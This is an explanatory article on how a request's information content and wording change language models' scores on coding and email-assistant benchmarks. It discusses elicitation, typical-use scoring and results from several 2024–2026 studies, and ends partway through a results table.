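# How the form of a request changes what a language model appears able to do, and what this means for testing

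## What a request contains and what a test score measures

A large language model is a program that continues text. A request, also called a prompt, is the text that a person or a test gives the model to get a task done or a question answered. The same model can produce quite different results on the same problem depending on the form of the request, so two people can honestly disagree about whether the model is any good. This also complicates formal testing, because a benchmark (a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers) usually presents each task in only one form, and people then cite the resulting percentage as a measure of what the model can do.

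In a constructed example, a program contains a function, parse_date, that turns text such as "7 October 2026" into a date. The function crashes when it receives an empty string, meaning text with no characters. Four colleagues notice this, and each writes to the same model.

| Kind of request | What the colleague writes | What the model still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Terse request | "parse_date crashes on empty input, fix it" | What the function should do with empty input |
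| Explaining request | "parse_date crashes on an empty string. It should return None, because our import job treats None as missing." | Little that affects the repair |
| Direct question | "Why does parse_date crash on an empty string?" | Whether the asker also wants a repair, and which one |
| Indirect request | "parse_date crashes on an empty string." | Any statement of what the asker wants |

The crash could sensibly be repaired in several ways. The function could return None (Python's value for "nothing here"), stop with a clear error message, or fall back on today's date. All three address the reported crash, but only the first suits the import job. If the model chooses the error message, the import job still fails, and the first colleague may well conclude that the model cannot fix a three-line bug. But the request was underspecified, meaning it lacked the facts needed to tell which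 of several results its author wanted.

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) found that real users usually write requests as sparse as the terse version, and its example of such a request is nearly identical. The paper studies coding agents, which are models that edit and run code in repeated steps.

### Two meanings of "explain or ask"

Advice to "explain instead of just asking" can mean two things. A user can explain the task to the model, as the second colleague does, which changes the information the model receives. Or a user can ask the model for an explanation, as the third colleague does, which changes the kind of output requested.

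A single message can both describe the import job and ask why the function fails to return None. The terse request does neither. If the third colleague comes away impressed and the first annoyed, this does not show that questions work better than commands, because they wanted different things, which must be judged by different standards. An explanation of the crash can be entirely correct without settling what the function should return.

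### Information content and wording

The four messages also differ in information content and wording, which are easy to confuse. Information content is the set of facts a request gives about the task. Wording is how the request expresses those facts. "Pls fix parse_date, it blows up when the input is empty" has the same information content as the terse request but different wording. Adding an instruction to return None changes the information content, however it is worded.

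*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (Baek, Lee and Shin, 2026) describes two users seeking advice from a chatbot. One wants a quiet laptop for academic writing and gives a price limit, a minimum amount of memory and a screen size. The other asks for any suggestion and admits to not knowing what they need. Baek and colleagues studied 16,447 opening messages in which people sought advice from chatbots, and found that the way people asked was largely separable from the topic. A test that covers many topics may therefore still cover only a few ways of asking.

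Their measure of manner, though, mixes information with wording. It includes specificity and hard limits, which are mostly information, and hedging and sentence form, which are mostly wording. If the first laptop buyer gets a better answer, the improvement may be due entirely to the price limit and not to the confident tone. Chat logs also don't show what a user really wanted, so Baek and colleagues claim only an association between the manner of asking and the reply.

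Separating the two requires an experiment that changes the request but keeps the task the same. Kim and colleagues built 381 families of requests from existing coding benchmarks, and every request in a family calls for the same correct change to the code. They sort the information in a bug report into the observed failure, the desired behaviour, the steps that reproduce the fault, the software environment and everything else. They describe style separately, by formality, sentence type, expressed certainty and perspective. In their scheme, the terse request about parse_date contains only an observed failure, and "it should return None" is desired behaviour.

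### Why the form of a request can matter

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the core of the model as a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and returns one score for every token in its vocabulary. Surrounding software turns the scores into probabilities, picks the next token, adds it to the list, and runs the function again.

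Every token of the request is therefore part of the input at every step of the answer. Two phrasings with the same content are different inputs, so they may produce different outputs. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a query, which is the problem itself, from the input that a model processes. A prompting strategy is the rule that converts a query into an input. For addition, the query (23, 34) might become "What is 23 + 34?" or "What is the sum of 23 and 34?". In commercial products, the user's message is often only part of the input, since the developer may insert instructions before it.

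Training shapes which continuation is likely. A base model, which has had only its first training on large amounts of text, has learned to continue documents. Given the fourth colleague's bare remark, it could add another complaint, as if writing a bug report. Developers therefore give it instruction training, using requests paired with good responses and ratings of its outputs, until a remark like that tends to produce an offer of help or a repair.

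Further training can make a large difference to a model's score. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models, ran successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks, using the same simple scaffold (software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps) for each. The base model succeeded on about 5% of the tasks, even with demonstrations of the expected behaviour in its prompt. The version released in June 2023, after OpenAI's further training, succeeded on about 30%. METR spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt, so more work on it would probably have narrowed the difference. These models are now old, but the same mechanism still applies.

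Developers use this training partly to teach models to guess sensibly what a user intends. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. Under these rules, the assistant should consider which actions depend heavily on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. Even a good guess only picks the most likely reading of the text, and training on other people's requests cannot supply the details of this particular import job that the message leaves out.

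Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes reasoning models as generating and comparing several possibilities before settling on one. The text they produce along the way becomes part of the input, so the final answer depends on it too. This could help a good deal with the terse request. A coding agent that can open the project's files might find the import job, write a note that the job treats None as missing, and choose the repair accordingly. If the job is in another team's code, the agent won't find it.

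The form of the request still matters in practice. Kim and colleagues tested seven models with reasoning switched on, and every one solved fewer tasks when given realistic, sparse requests than when given the original descriptions. The seven did not include the strongest models of the time, which may recover more of the missing information.

### Capability, performance and elicitation

What a model does on one occasion can differ from what it is able to do. Cognitive scientists call the first performance and the second competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand the question's wording. Her poor performance reveals little about her competence.

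People who test AI mostly use "capability" to mean competence. Harding and Sharadin define it roughly as follows: a model has a capability if, in some circumstances (a prompt, a sampling method, a set of tools), it reliably succeeds at the task when it "tries". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts this definition for evaluators.

Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for whether a model "tries" to do something, which implies nothing about a mind. An output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the phrasing does. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever comes next, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but it would also have been 57 for 24 + 34, so it is no evidence that the model can add. The definition also requires reliable success, so one lucky reply is not enough.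 But the model need only succeed reliably in some suitable circumstances, so failure under one prompt does not show that it lacks the ability.

Elicitation is the work of finding the circumstances in which a model shows what it can do, using prompts, examples, tools or further training. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the common techniques. Testers write prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, select the best of several answers it produces, or place it in a scaffold. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved results about as much as using five to twenty times as much computing power in training.

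An elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test obtained from a model and the performance better elicitation would obtain. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, success rose from 30% with a simple scaffold to 38% after METR improved the prompts and tools and had a second trained model choose among eight candidate actions at each step. The apparent gap was 8 percentage points, although the sample was too small to distinguish it from no improvement. The gap would have been much larger for an evaluator who had tested only the base model, which scored 5%.

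*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) concludes from gaps like these that a claim about a model's capabilities applies only to one test configuration if it omits how the testers elicited them. In the paper's audit of published evaluations, only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off, so readers of the rest cannot tell which setting produced the scores.

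### Three scores for one model

The dependence on the request is easy to write down. Let s(task, prompt) be the probability that a model succeeds at a task when it receives a particular prompt. A single score for the model then requires a decision about which prompts to count. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, made the general case for taking that decision openly, since the benchmarks they examined mostly relied on one instruction template per task and results moved when the template changed. Three decisions matter here:

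- The benchmark-prompt score is the average of s(task, prompt) over all tasks, using the single wording that the test supplies for each.
- The typical-use score averages s(task, prompt) over the requests that real users send, so that a common kind of request counts for more than a rare one.
- The best-prompt score is the success rate under the best prompt found in a stated search.

Suppose a test has 100 tasks like the parse_date repair. The model solves 60 of them from full descriptions and 50 from terse requests, and 80% of users write terse requests while the rest write full descriptions. The test supplies full descriptions, so the benchmark-prompt score is 60. The typical-use score is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 40 + 12 = 52. If the search for a best prompt covers just these two forms, each applied to the whole test, the best-prompt score is also 60, because full descriptions score higher than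 terse requests.

The model is the same in all three calculations. Its typical-use score would rise to 55 if half the users wrote full descriptions. A longer search might find a prompt with which the model solves 70 tasks, and the three scores would then all differ, at 52, 60 and 70. The 8 points between the first two would reflect how people write, and the 10 points between the last two would be an elicitation gap.

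The benchmark and typical-use scores can also rank models differently. A rival model might solve 58 tasks from full descriptions and 56 from terse requests. It would score lower on the benchmark, 58 to 60, but higher in typical use, 56.4 to 52. Mizrahi and colleagues found a real case of this kind with older models. On one benchmark, models based on LLaMA matched those based on T5 when each had its best instruction, but fell behind when the score was an average over many paraphrases. That average is similar to the typical-use score, but it doesn't weight the paraphrases by how often users write them.

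The benchmark-prompt score is good for comparing models, or successive versions of one model, under identical conditions. The test is also cheap to run and easy to repeat. The score predicts a user's experience only to the extent that the user's requests resemble the benchmark's prompts. Harding and Sharadin discuss this as ecological validity, the similarity between the test and the setting in which people will use the model.

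A company deciding whether to give a model to its staff should care most about the typical-use score. Estimating it requires a sample of real requests. Ideally, the company would also look at the spread of scores, since an average of 52 can hide a group of users for whom almost nothing works. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) presents a way to estimate the whole distribution of scores across more than 100 prompt templates from a limited number of runs, though the templates still have to resemble what people write.

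The best-prompt score matters to developers, who can build one good prompt into a product. It matters even more for safety, where the concern is what a determined person could get the model to do. In its example guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024) points out that once a model is in wide use, many people will try many approaches, and that clever prompts and tools make it hard to put an upper limit on what they might achieve. Any best-prompt score therefore depends on the search that produced it. The score also partly reflects luck if evaluators choose the best prompt on the same tasks that produce the final score. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators refine their methods on one set of tasks and take the score from another.

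The search for the best prompt also needs a rule about what information the prompt may contain. If it contained the finished repair, the model would score perfectly, but the test would measure almost nothing. METR's guidelines allow evaluators to add facts that help across all tasks, such as the current date or how the tools work. If a model fails because it lacks a hint specific to one task, the guidelines treat that as a real limitation of the model. They would, however, class ambiguous instructions as a bug in the task, for example if a test gave the model only "parse_date crashes on empty input, fix it" and then failed it for raising a clear error instead of returning None.

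## Short requests for code

The terse request in the parse_date example leaves out the fact that an empty string should return None, so the import job breaks. Kim and colleagues measured how often real requests omit such facts, and how many more tasks a coding agent fails when they do.

### What developers leave out

Kim and colleagues took their real requests from SWE-chat, a public record of developers' sessions with coding agents. From the first messages of these sessions, they kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or help with a bug. More than half of these were not the developer's own writing. Another model had generated 542, and software tools had inserted or wrapped 273. They dropped these and 56 others, mostly personal templates and bare links, which left 718 requests, 427 for bug fixes and 291 for new features.

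They compared these with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks built from problem reports in public software projects and the code changes that resolved them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sorted the text of both collections into fields.

| Field | Example | Real requests | Benchmark descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem (bug fixes) | "parse_date crashes on an empty string" | 99.8% | 100% |
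| Desired behaviour (bug fixes) | "It should return None" | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Reproduction steps (bug fixes) | The line of code that triggers the crash | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Environment (bug fixes) | The operating system and Python version | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Additional information (bug fixes) | A link to an earlier discussion | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| Motivation (feature requests) | "Add a strict mode, because bad dates slip through" | 8.9% | 96.1% |

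Overall, 88% of the real requests contained nothing beyond the problem itself, apart from occasional extras such as a link or date. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were that sparse. The scheme has a field for desired behaviour only in bug fixes, because a feature request already says what the user wants, and a field for motivation only in feature requests. The study doesn't measure whether it helps to give a reason for a bug fix, as the colleague did by explaining that "our import job treats None as missing".

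Sparse requests can still be long. The real ones averaged 1,427 characters, not far below the low end of the 1,672 to 2,776 characters typical of the coding benchmarks in the comparison. This is probably partly because developers paste in error messages, which the scheme counts as part of the problem. A developer can send forty lines of error output without saying what the program should have done.

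### What sparse requests cost

To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues needed tasks from which they could remove any field, so they kept only those whose descriptions had every field. For 101 bug fixes that lacked only the environment details, they copied those details from the system in which the tests run. Quality checks left the 381 families, 192 of them bug fixes and 189 feature requests. For the realistic version of each task, they kept the problem, included the additional information in about a quarter of cases, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite the text in the casual, commanding style of real users.

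Seven models attempted both versions of every task, three times each. All used the same simple scaffold, which gave them a command line and at most 100 steps.

| Model | Tasks solved, original description | Tasks solved, realistic request | Change in points | Cost per task, in US cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 | 3.0 → 3.2 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 | 15.3 → 16.1 |
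| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 | 1.3 → 1.3 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 | 5.6 → 6.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 | 2.2 → 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 | 33.9 → 33.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 | 17.8 → 18.1 |

The average fall was 6.4 percentage points, or about 14% of what each model had solved before. The fall was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for feature requests (3.7 points).

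The ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth place to second and overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per task. The evidence for this reversal is fairly thin. On plain averages, the two models moved only 1.5 points relative to each other. Kim and colleagues report a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points, but they count a task as a success if at least two of the three runs solve it. It is safer to conclude that a buyer who relied on the original ranking could have paid much more for Qwen3.7 Plus without getting better results on realistic requests.

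Six of the seven models also cost more to run on the realistic requests, by 6.2% on average, and took 1.8% more steps. Kim and colleagues interpret this as extra exploration to make up for the missing information. If so, the models explored only slightly more, since 1.8% of a typical 50-step run is about one step.

The study included no leading frontier models. Kim and colleagues name GPT-5.6, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 as absent, and developers have released stronger models since. Among the seven models tested, sparse requests reduced the successes of the better models by about the same fraction as those of the weaker ones, so there is no sign that general strength protects against this loss. But it would be risky to extend this finding to models well outside the tested range.

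The study also sent each model only one message. Real users can reply "no, it should return None" and get the right fix on the second attempt, and some agents ask a clarifying question first. The realistic score is therefore closest to a typical-use score for people who send one request and accept the result.

### Which missing facts matter

For four of the models, Kim and colleagues then removed fields from the bug-fix requests one at a time. They removed additional information first, then the environment and the reproduction steps, and finally the desired behaviour.

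| Model | Original description | All fields, casual style | Problem and desired behaviour | Problem only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59.4% | 57.8% | 56.6% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.2% | 56.4% | 52.8% | 45.3% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 54.9% | 55.7% | 55.4% | 46.5% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 52.8% | 45.7% |

Removing the first three fields together lowered scores by 1.8 points on average. The only statistically significant change from those removals was an improvement, when MiMo V2.5 lost the environment details. Removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered scores by 7.1 to 8.9 points, 8.0 on average, and the fall was significant for all four models.

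With the two DeepSeek models, Kim and colleagues also added the desired behaviour to five different combinations of other fields. Success rose by 6.4 to 10.4 points each time, so the order of removal does not explain the effect. Requests that gave the problem and the desired behaviour also did better, by 3.8 to 6.1 points, than requests that gave the problem and additional information, so extra text alone does not explain it either. In the parse_date example, the useful addition to the first colleague's request would have been "it should return None".

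The evidence on motivation is weaker. Removing it from feature requests lowered success by 3.4 points on average, but only DeepSeek V4 Flash showed a significant fall (7.1 points). The other three models lost between 1.8 and 2.8 points. The paper's abstract describes the effect of motivation as significant, but the statistical evidence is mixed. The 95% confidence interval for the average gain runs from 0.2 to 8.2 points, just excluding zero, while a separate test across software projects gives a p-value of 0.076, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Motivation probably helps somewhat. Kim and colleagues suggest that its effect is smaller because a feature request already describes the desired behaviour.

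The first two columns of results in the table differ only in style, since both versions contain the same information. For bug fixes, the casual rewrite changed success by between −1.6 and +0.9 points, with an average of zero. For feature requests, it changed success by between −3.9 and +0.7 points, with an average of −1.8. None of the eight comparisons was significant. This is decent evidence against a large effect of style in this setting, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. For one model on feature requests, the confidence interval ran from −8.8 to +3.6 points. The rewrite also changed four aspects of style at once, always in the same direction, and left code and error messages unchanged.

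### When the failure lies in the request

The benchmarks behind these results grade an answer by running tests that the model does not see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that one set of tests must change from failing to passing, which indicates that the repair worked, and another set must keep passing, which indicates that the repair broke nothing else.

Suppose a hidden test for parse_date requires the function to return None for an empty string. A model given the terse request writes a function that raises a clear error instead, and it fails the test. Whether this failure counts against the model depends on where it could have found out that the function should return None.

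If the import job is in the same repository (the project's collection of code files), a careful programmer would find it by checking which code calls parse_date, so a model that doesn't check has a real weakness. If the job is in another team's code, raising an error and returning None are equally reasonable, and a model passes the test only if it happens to guess None. A model can even fail because it follows the project's conventions, if every neighbouring function raises an error on bad input.

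This distinction fits the results for the separate fields quite well. An agent with a command line can look up the Python version and can often reproduce a crash by calling the function, but the desired behaviour is often a decision that nobody wrote down. However, Kim and colleagues did not sort their tasks by whether the agent could recover the missing facts, so their results don't show how much of the 8-point loss came from agents searching too little and how much from facts they had no way to find.

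The way Kim and colleagues built their requests probably increases the share of impossible guesses. Each SWE-bench Pro task includes a list of requirements stating the behaviour that the hidden tests check. They merged this list into the task description before dividing the description into fields, so removing the desired behaviour can remove the exact sentence that a test enforces. Where the benchmark supplied function signatures (the names and inputs of functions), they kept these available in a separate document, which rules out some failures caused only by wrong names.

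The user who needed None still has a broken import job, so a typical-use score should include the failure. But the failure isn't good evidence that the model cannot write the repair. Stating the desired behaviour turned failure into success in a net total of about 8% of the bug-fix tasks.

Even the full descriptions in these benchmarks sometimes omit details needed to pass the tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, reports material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 problems that models often failed. OpenAI had selected troublesome problems, so that share does not apply to the whole benchmark, but those faults alone would affect about 16% of its 500 tasks. In one of OpenAI's examples, the hidden tests import a function by the name get_annotation, so a solution that gives the function any other name fails before any checks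 run. In another, the original code change fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function, but the task description covers only one. Models often fixed that fault and then failed the tests for the other two.

SWE-bench Pro has similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes this to tasks from real projects that are too strict, too vague or misleading when used as tests. In the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, someone who audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable because they are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow.

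These faults distort the comparison between full and sparse requests less than they distort the scores themselves. Both versions of a task face the same tests, so a task that no model can pass fails in both and adds nothing to the gap. Prior exposure may matter more. OpenAI found evidence that models trained on the Verified problems were more likely to succeed, because they had extra information needed to pass the underspecified tests. A model that has memorised the original repair depends less on the user stating the desired behaviour. For private code that no model has been trained on, sparse requests could therefore lower scores by more than 6.4 points.

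### How much detail small problems need

The effect of a prompt's detail is easier to trace in small programming problems, where the model only has to write one function and the prompt contains nearly all the information available. A coding agent, however, can search a repository for facts the prompt leaves out.

Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, did this with two benchmarks. HumanEval has 164 short Python problems. ParEval covers scientific computing, and they used 60 of its ordinary C++ problems and 60 that require OpenMP, a system for splitting work across processor cores. For each problem, GPT-4.1 wrote a very detailed description from the reference solution, and another model summarised it within limits ranging from 10 to 200 words. The least detailed prompt contained only the function's signature and any necessary setup code.

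Zi and colleagues tested eight models from the Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3 families, all small or old by current standards. On HumanEval, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 28.0% of problems from the signature alone, 79.9% with a 50-word description, 86.0% with 100 words and 92.1% with 200 words. With the fullest description, it fell back to 86.0%, about the same as with the benchmark's original prompt. They suggest that very long prompts may be redundant or overload the model. The drop was 10 problems out of 164, with one run per prompt, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

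On ParEval, scores keep rising as the descriptions get longer. On the ordinary C++ problems, the same model scored 86.7% with 75 words, 90.0% with 150, and 98.3% with the fullest description. On the OpenMP problems, it scored 48.3% without a description, 80.0% with 200 words, and 96.7% with the fullest description. With the benchmark's original prompts, it had scored 80.0% on the ordinary problems and 66.7% on the OpenMP ones, so a test that used only those prompts would have made the model look much weaker at parallel programming.

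The 30-point gain on OpenMP shows that the model could write a working OpenMP program once someone had worked out the method, but not that it could have worked out the method itself. The fullest descriptions explain the reference solution step by step, so the model is largely translating those steps into code. Zi and colleagues also edited or regenerated 25 of the fullest ParEval descriptions until the 14-billion-parameter model met a target success rate. METR's guidelines count the need for a task-specific hint as a limitation of the model, so much of this gain would not qualify as better elicitation under them.

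As the summaries in the study grew longer, descriptions of inputs and outputs, handling of edge cases such as empty strings, and step-by-step plans all became much more common. But longer summaries contain more of almost everything, and Zi and colleagues did not remove these details one at a time, so they present them as candidates for further study.

In another comparison, they kept a random 80% of the paragraphs in the fullest HumanEval descriptions, and the 14-billion-parameter model solved 74.7% of the problems. It solved 86.0% when given summaries of at most 100 words. A short description of the whole task was more useful than a detailed one with parts missing. This agrees with the finding from the repository tasks that the choice of facts matters more than their number.

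### When removing detail does little harm, or helps

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, started with complete prompts and damaged them in three ways. They deleted a single constraint, such as a limit on the size of the input. They made the wording vaguer, for example by changing "sort" to "arrange" and giving functions and variables less informative names. They also added typing and formatting errors.

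They applied these changes to HumanEval and to 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, and tested ten models. Eight were older open models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. They measured the success rate and how many failed solutions a change repaired for every correct solution it broke.

| Change to the prompt | HumanEval, average change | LiveCodeBench, average change | HumanEval, repaired per broken | LiveCodeBench, repaired per broken |
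|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constraint deleted | −11.8 points | −0.9 points | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Vaguer wording | −7.1 points | −0.2 points | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Typing and formatting errors | −1.5 points | −0.4 points | not given | not given |

On HumanEval, vaguer wording broke about five solutions for every two it repaired. On LiveCodeBench, the repairs and breakages almost cancelled out.

Akli and colleagues explain the contrast mainly by redundancy. A HumanEval problem is a function signature and a short description, 231 characters on average. A LiveCodeBench problem gives a full explanation, a list of constraints, the input and output formats, and several worked examples, so the same fact often appears more than once. One of its problems asks for the smallest possible sum of an array of distinct positive integers in which no two add up to k. Without the words "distinct positive", the description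 would allow negative numbers, and the sum would have no minimum. But the problem still includes an example in which five numbers and k = 4 give 18. Only distinct positive integers give that minimum (1, 2, 4, 5 and 6), so an attentive reader can recover the missing words.

A terse request like the one about parse_date has no such backup. If the user omits the desired behaviour, nothing else in the message conveys it.

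The second proposed mechanism is that some details in a prompt mislead the model. In one LiveCodeBench problem, roads of various lengths connect a set of cities, and the task is to find the shortest trip that visits them all. The correct method doubles the total length of the roads and subtracts the longest route between any two cities. With the original prompt, the model's program subtracted the longest single road instead. In the sample case, the roads total 9, the longest road is 4 and the longest route is 7, so the program gave 18 − 4 = 14 instead of 18 − 7 = 11. After Akli and colleagues deleted the line that limited road lengths to one billion, the model's program subtracted the longest route and passed.

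Their explanation, which is plausible, is that the limit and a note in the problem about overflow (numbers too large for the computer to store) led the model to a familiar but unsuitable formula. The model didn't need the deleted line, because whole numbers in Python can grow as large as memory allows. The example therefore shows that an irrelevant fact can do harm, but not that a model does better without knowing what the user wants. Of the 27 problems on which deleting a constraint helped at least two models, 20 had lost a limit on values or sizes.

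It is less clear how common misleading details are. Akli and colleagues ran each prompt once, and any change to a prompt can tip a borderline answer either way. Judging by their totals, typing and formatting errors seem to have repaired about 296 solutions on LiveCodeBench, almost the same number as deleting constraints did (294). Vaguer wording helped two or more models on 69 problems, which they emphasise, but roughly 60 problems would have had at least two repairs if the 411 repairs from vaguer wording had been spread at random over the 1,055 problems. Some of the repairs they traced to misleading cues may therefore have been luck. They describe the study as exploratory and call for controlled experiments.

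The ratios of repairs to breakages can also mislead. A model can only repair a solution that was failing, and the strongest models had almost no failing solutions on HumanEval. GPT-5 mini failed 6 of the 164 problems, so it could not have repaired as many solutions as it broke. The ratio of 0.89 for deleted constraints is an average of ten models' ratios, and one weak model with twice as many repairs as breakages raises it. Over all ten models, deleting a constraint on LiveCodeBench repaired 294 solutions and broke 387. GPT-5 mini fell from 52.5% to 48.5%, while the average loss was 0.9 points. Rich descriptions therefore reduced the harm from deleting constraints but did not eliminate it.

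### The same wrong answer every time

Running a request several times may reveal that it is underspecified. If half the attempts return None and half raise an error, the request evidently left the choice open. If all of them raise an error, one might conclude that the request was clear and the model got it wrong.

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) shows that this conclusion is unreliable. Richter and Papadakis had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 32B write ten programs for each task, then ran the programs on the same inputs and compared their behavior. The programs often behaved identically, even when the task description allowed several readings. The researchers use the term "detrimental semantic collapse" for cases where all the attempts behave identically and are wrong.

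For example, one task in MBPP, a benchmark of beginners' Python problems, is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The model consistently returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the hidden tests accept only the largest whole number. Both readings are reasonable, and the description does not specify which is meant.

Depending on the model, 10% to 16% of the original MBPP tasks ended in collapse onto a wrong answer. The figure rose to between 23% and 55% when the descriptions were deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from what the original author intended. The altered description may no longer reveal that intention, so many of these failures come from the request, as the parse_date failure did.

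More attempts helped only a little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 44.0% of tasks in one attempt when given the ambiguous MBPP descriptions, compared with 79.7% when given the originals. When Richter and Papadakis gave it 25 attempts at each ambiguous task and counted the task as solved if any attempt passed, it solved 52.1%. A user who keeps resending the same terse request will often get the same unwanted repair, and may conclude that the model cannot do better.

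The study also offers some support for the redundancy explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5's single-attempt success rate fell by only 5.0 and 2.3 points, respectively, on underspecified versions of HumanEval and LiveCodeBench taken from Akli and colleagues. Richter and Papadakis attribute the small losses to the worked examples that remained in the prompts. The MBPP descriptions were altered in different and often harsher ways, so the comparison is rough.

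On LiveCodeBench, models already collapsed onto a wrong answer in 18% to 32% of tasks with the original descriptions, and the underspecified versions did not increase that rate. Those problems are hard, and a model can repeat a mistaken method as consistently as a mistaken reading. Ten identical failures on parse_date would therefore not show whether the model had misunderstood the code or had chosen to return an error message when the user wanted None. Adding "it should return None" and running the request again would be a much better test.

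## The same information in different words

Adding "it should return None" changes the facts in a request, so it can't show whether wording matters by itself.

To test the effect of wording alone, an experimenter takes tasks with known correct results and rewrites each request. A person or another model checks that each rewrite keeps every name and number and still calls for the same result. The model being tested then attempts both versions, and the experimenter compares the results task by task.

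This pairing makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a model answers 371 of 400 questions correctly in the original wording and 358 in a new one. Judging by the totals alone, the difference of 13 could easily be noise. But if 17 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 went from wrong to right, the change is harder to attribute to noise, because chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time.

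Any rewriting might do some harm, so a careful experiment also includes control rewrites in a plain style.

### Fourteen versions of a request to an email assistant

The totals of 371 and 358 come from Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, and the split of 17 to 4 follows from their reported p-value of 0.007. They tested assistants that answer questions about a person's email or carry out tasks with it, and varied style along five axes. The examples below are constructed rewrites of "Forward Maria's latest email about the budget to Tom."

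| Axis | Control style | Marked style | Example of the marked style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directness | Direct | Indirect | "Tom still hasn't seen Maria's latest email about the budget." |
| Formality | None | Formal | "Could you please forward Maria's latest email about the budget to Tom?" |
| Formality | None | Casual | "can u fwd maria's latest email about the budget to tom" |
| Verbosity | Concise | Verbose | "Sorry, my inbox is a mess today, could you forward Maria's latest email about the budget to Tom, and then I really need a coffee." |
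| Emotion | Calm | Charged | "I'm the one who gets blamed for this, just forward Tom Maria's latest email about the budget." |
| Grammaticality | Grammatical | Non-grammatical | "Maria latest email about budget, to Tom you forward?" |

The comparison of formal and informal wording has no control because neither register is neutral. Four more versions imitate Indian English, Colloquial Singapore English, Black South African English and Nigerian English. A rule-based program produced these by inserting grammatical features that linguists have documented for each variety.

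GPT-5.4 mini wrote the style versions. For each marked style, it wrote six candidates with different framings, so that the results would not depend on one stock phrase. Every rewrite then had to pass several checks. A program checked that it kept all numbers and protected details. GPT-5.4 judged whether it still made the same request and had the intended style. For four of the six marked styles, GPT-5.4 also judged whether a person could plausibly have typed the message. Dialect rewrites needed at least two documented features of the dialect to pass the style check. Two of the researchers labelled 120 rewrites by hand. They agreed with each other on every judgement of meaning, but on only 82.5% of the judgements of style and 80% of those of human-likeness.

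The three benchmarks set quite different work:

- EnronQA has 400 questions about people's email archives. A search program picks five emails from the person's inbox, and the model answers from those.
- ToolTalk has 50 conversations in which an agent uses software tools. A conversation succeeds only if the agent makes every required tool call and takes no incorrect action.
- WorkBench has 90 email tasks in a simulated office. A task succeeds only if the office's records end up exactly as they should.

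GPT-5.6 Terra attempted all three, with these results. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Version of the request | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (score) | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Verbose | −3.0* | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Charged | +0.5 | −8.7 | −8.5* |
| Non-grammatical | −1.8 | −9.3* | −4.1 |
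| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Control: direct | +0.3 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Control: concise | 0.0 | −9.0* | +4.1 |
| Control: calm | −0.5 | +1.3 | −1.9 |
| Control: grammatical | 0.0 | −4.8 | −2.6 |

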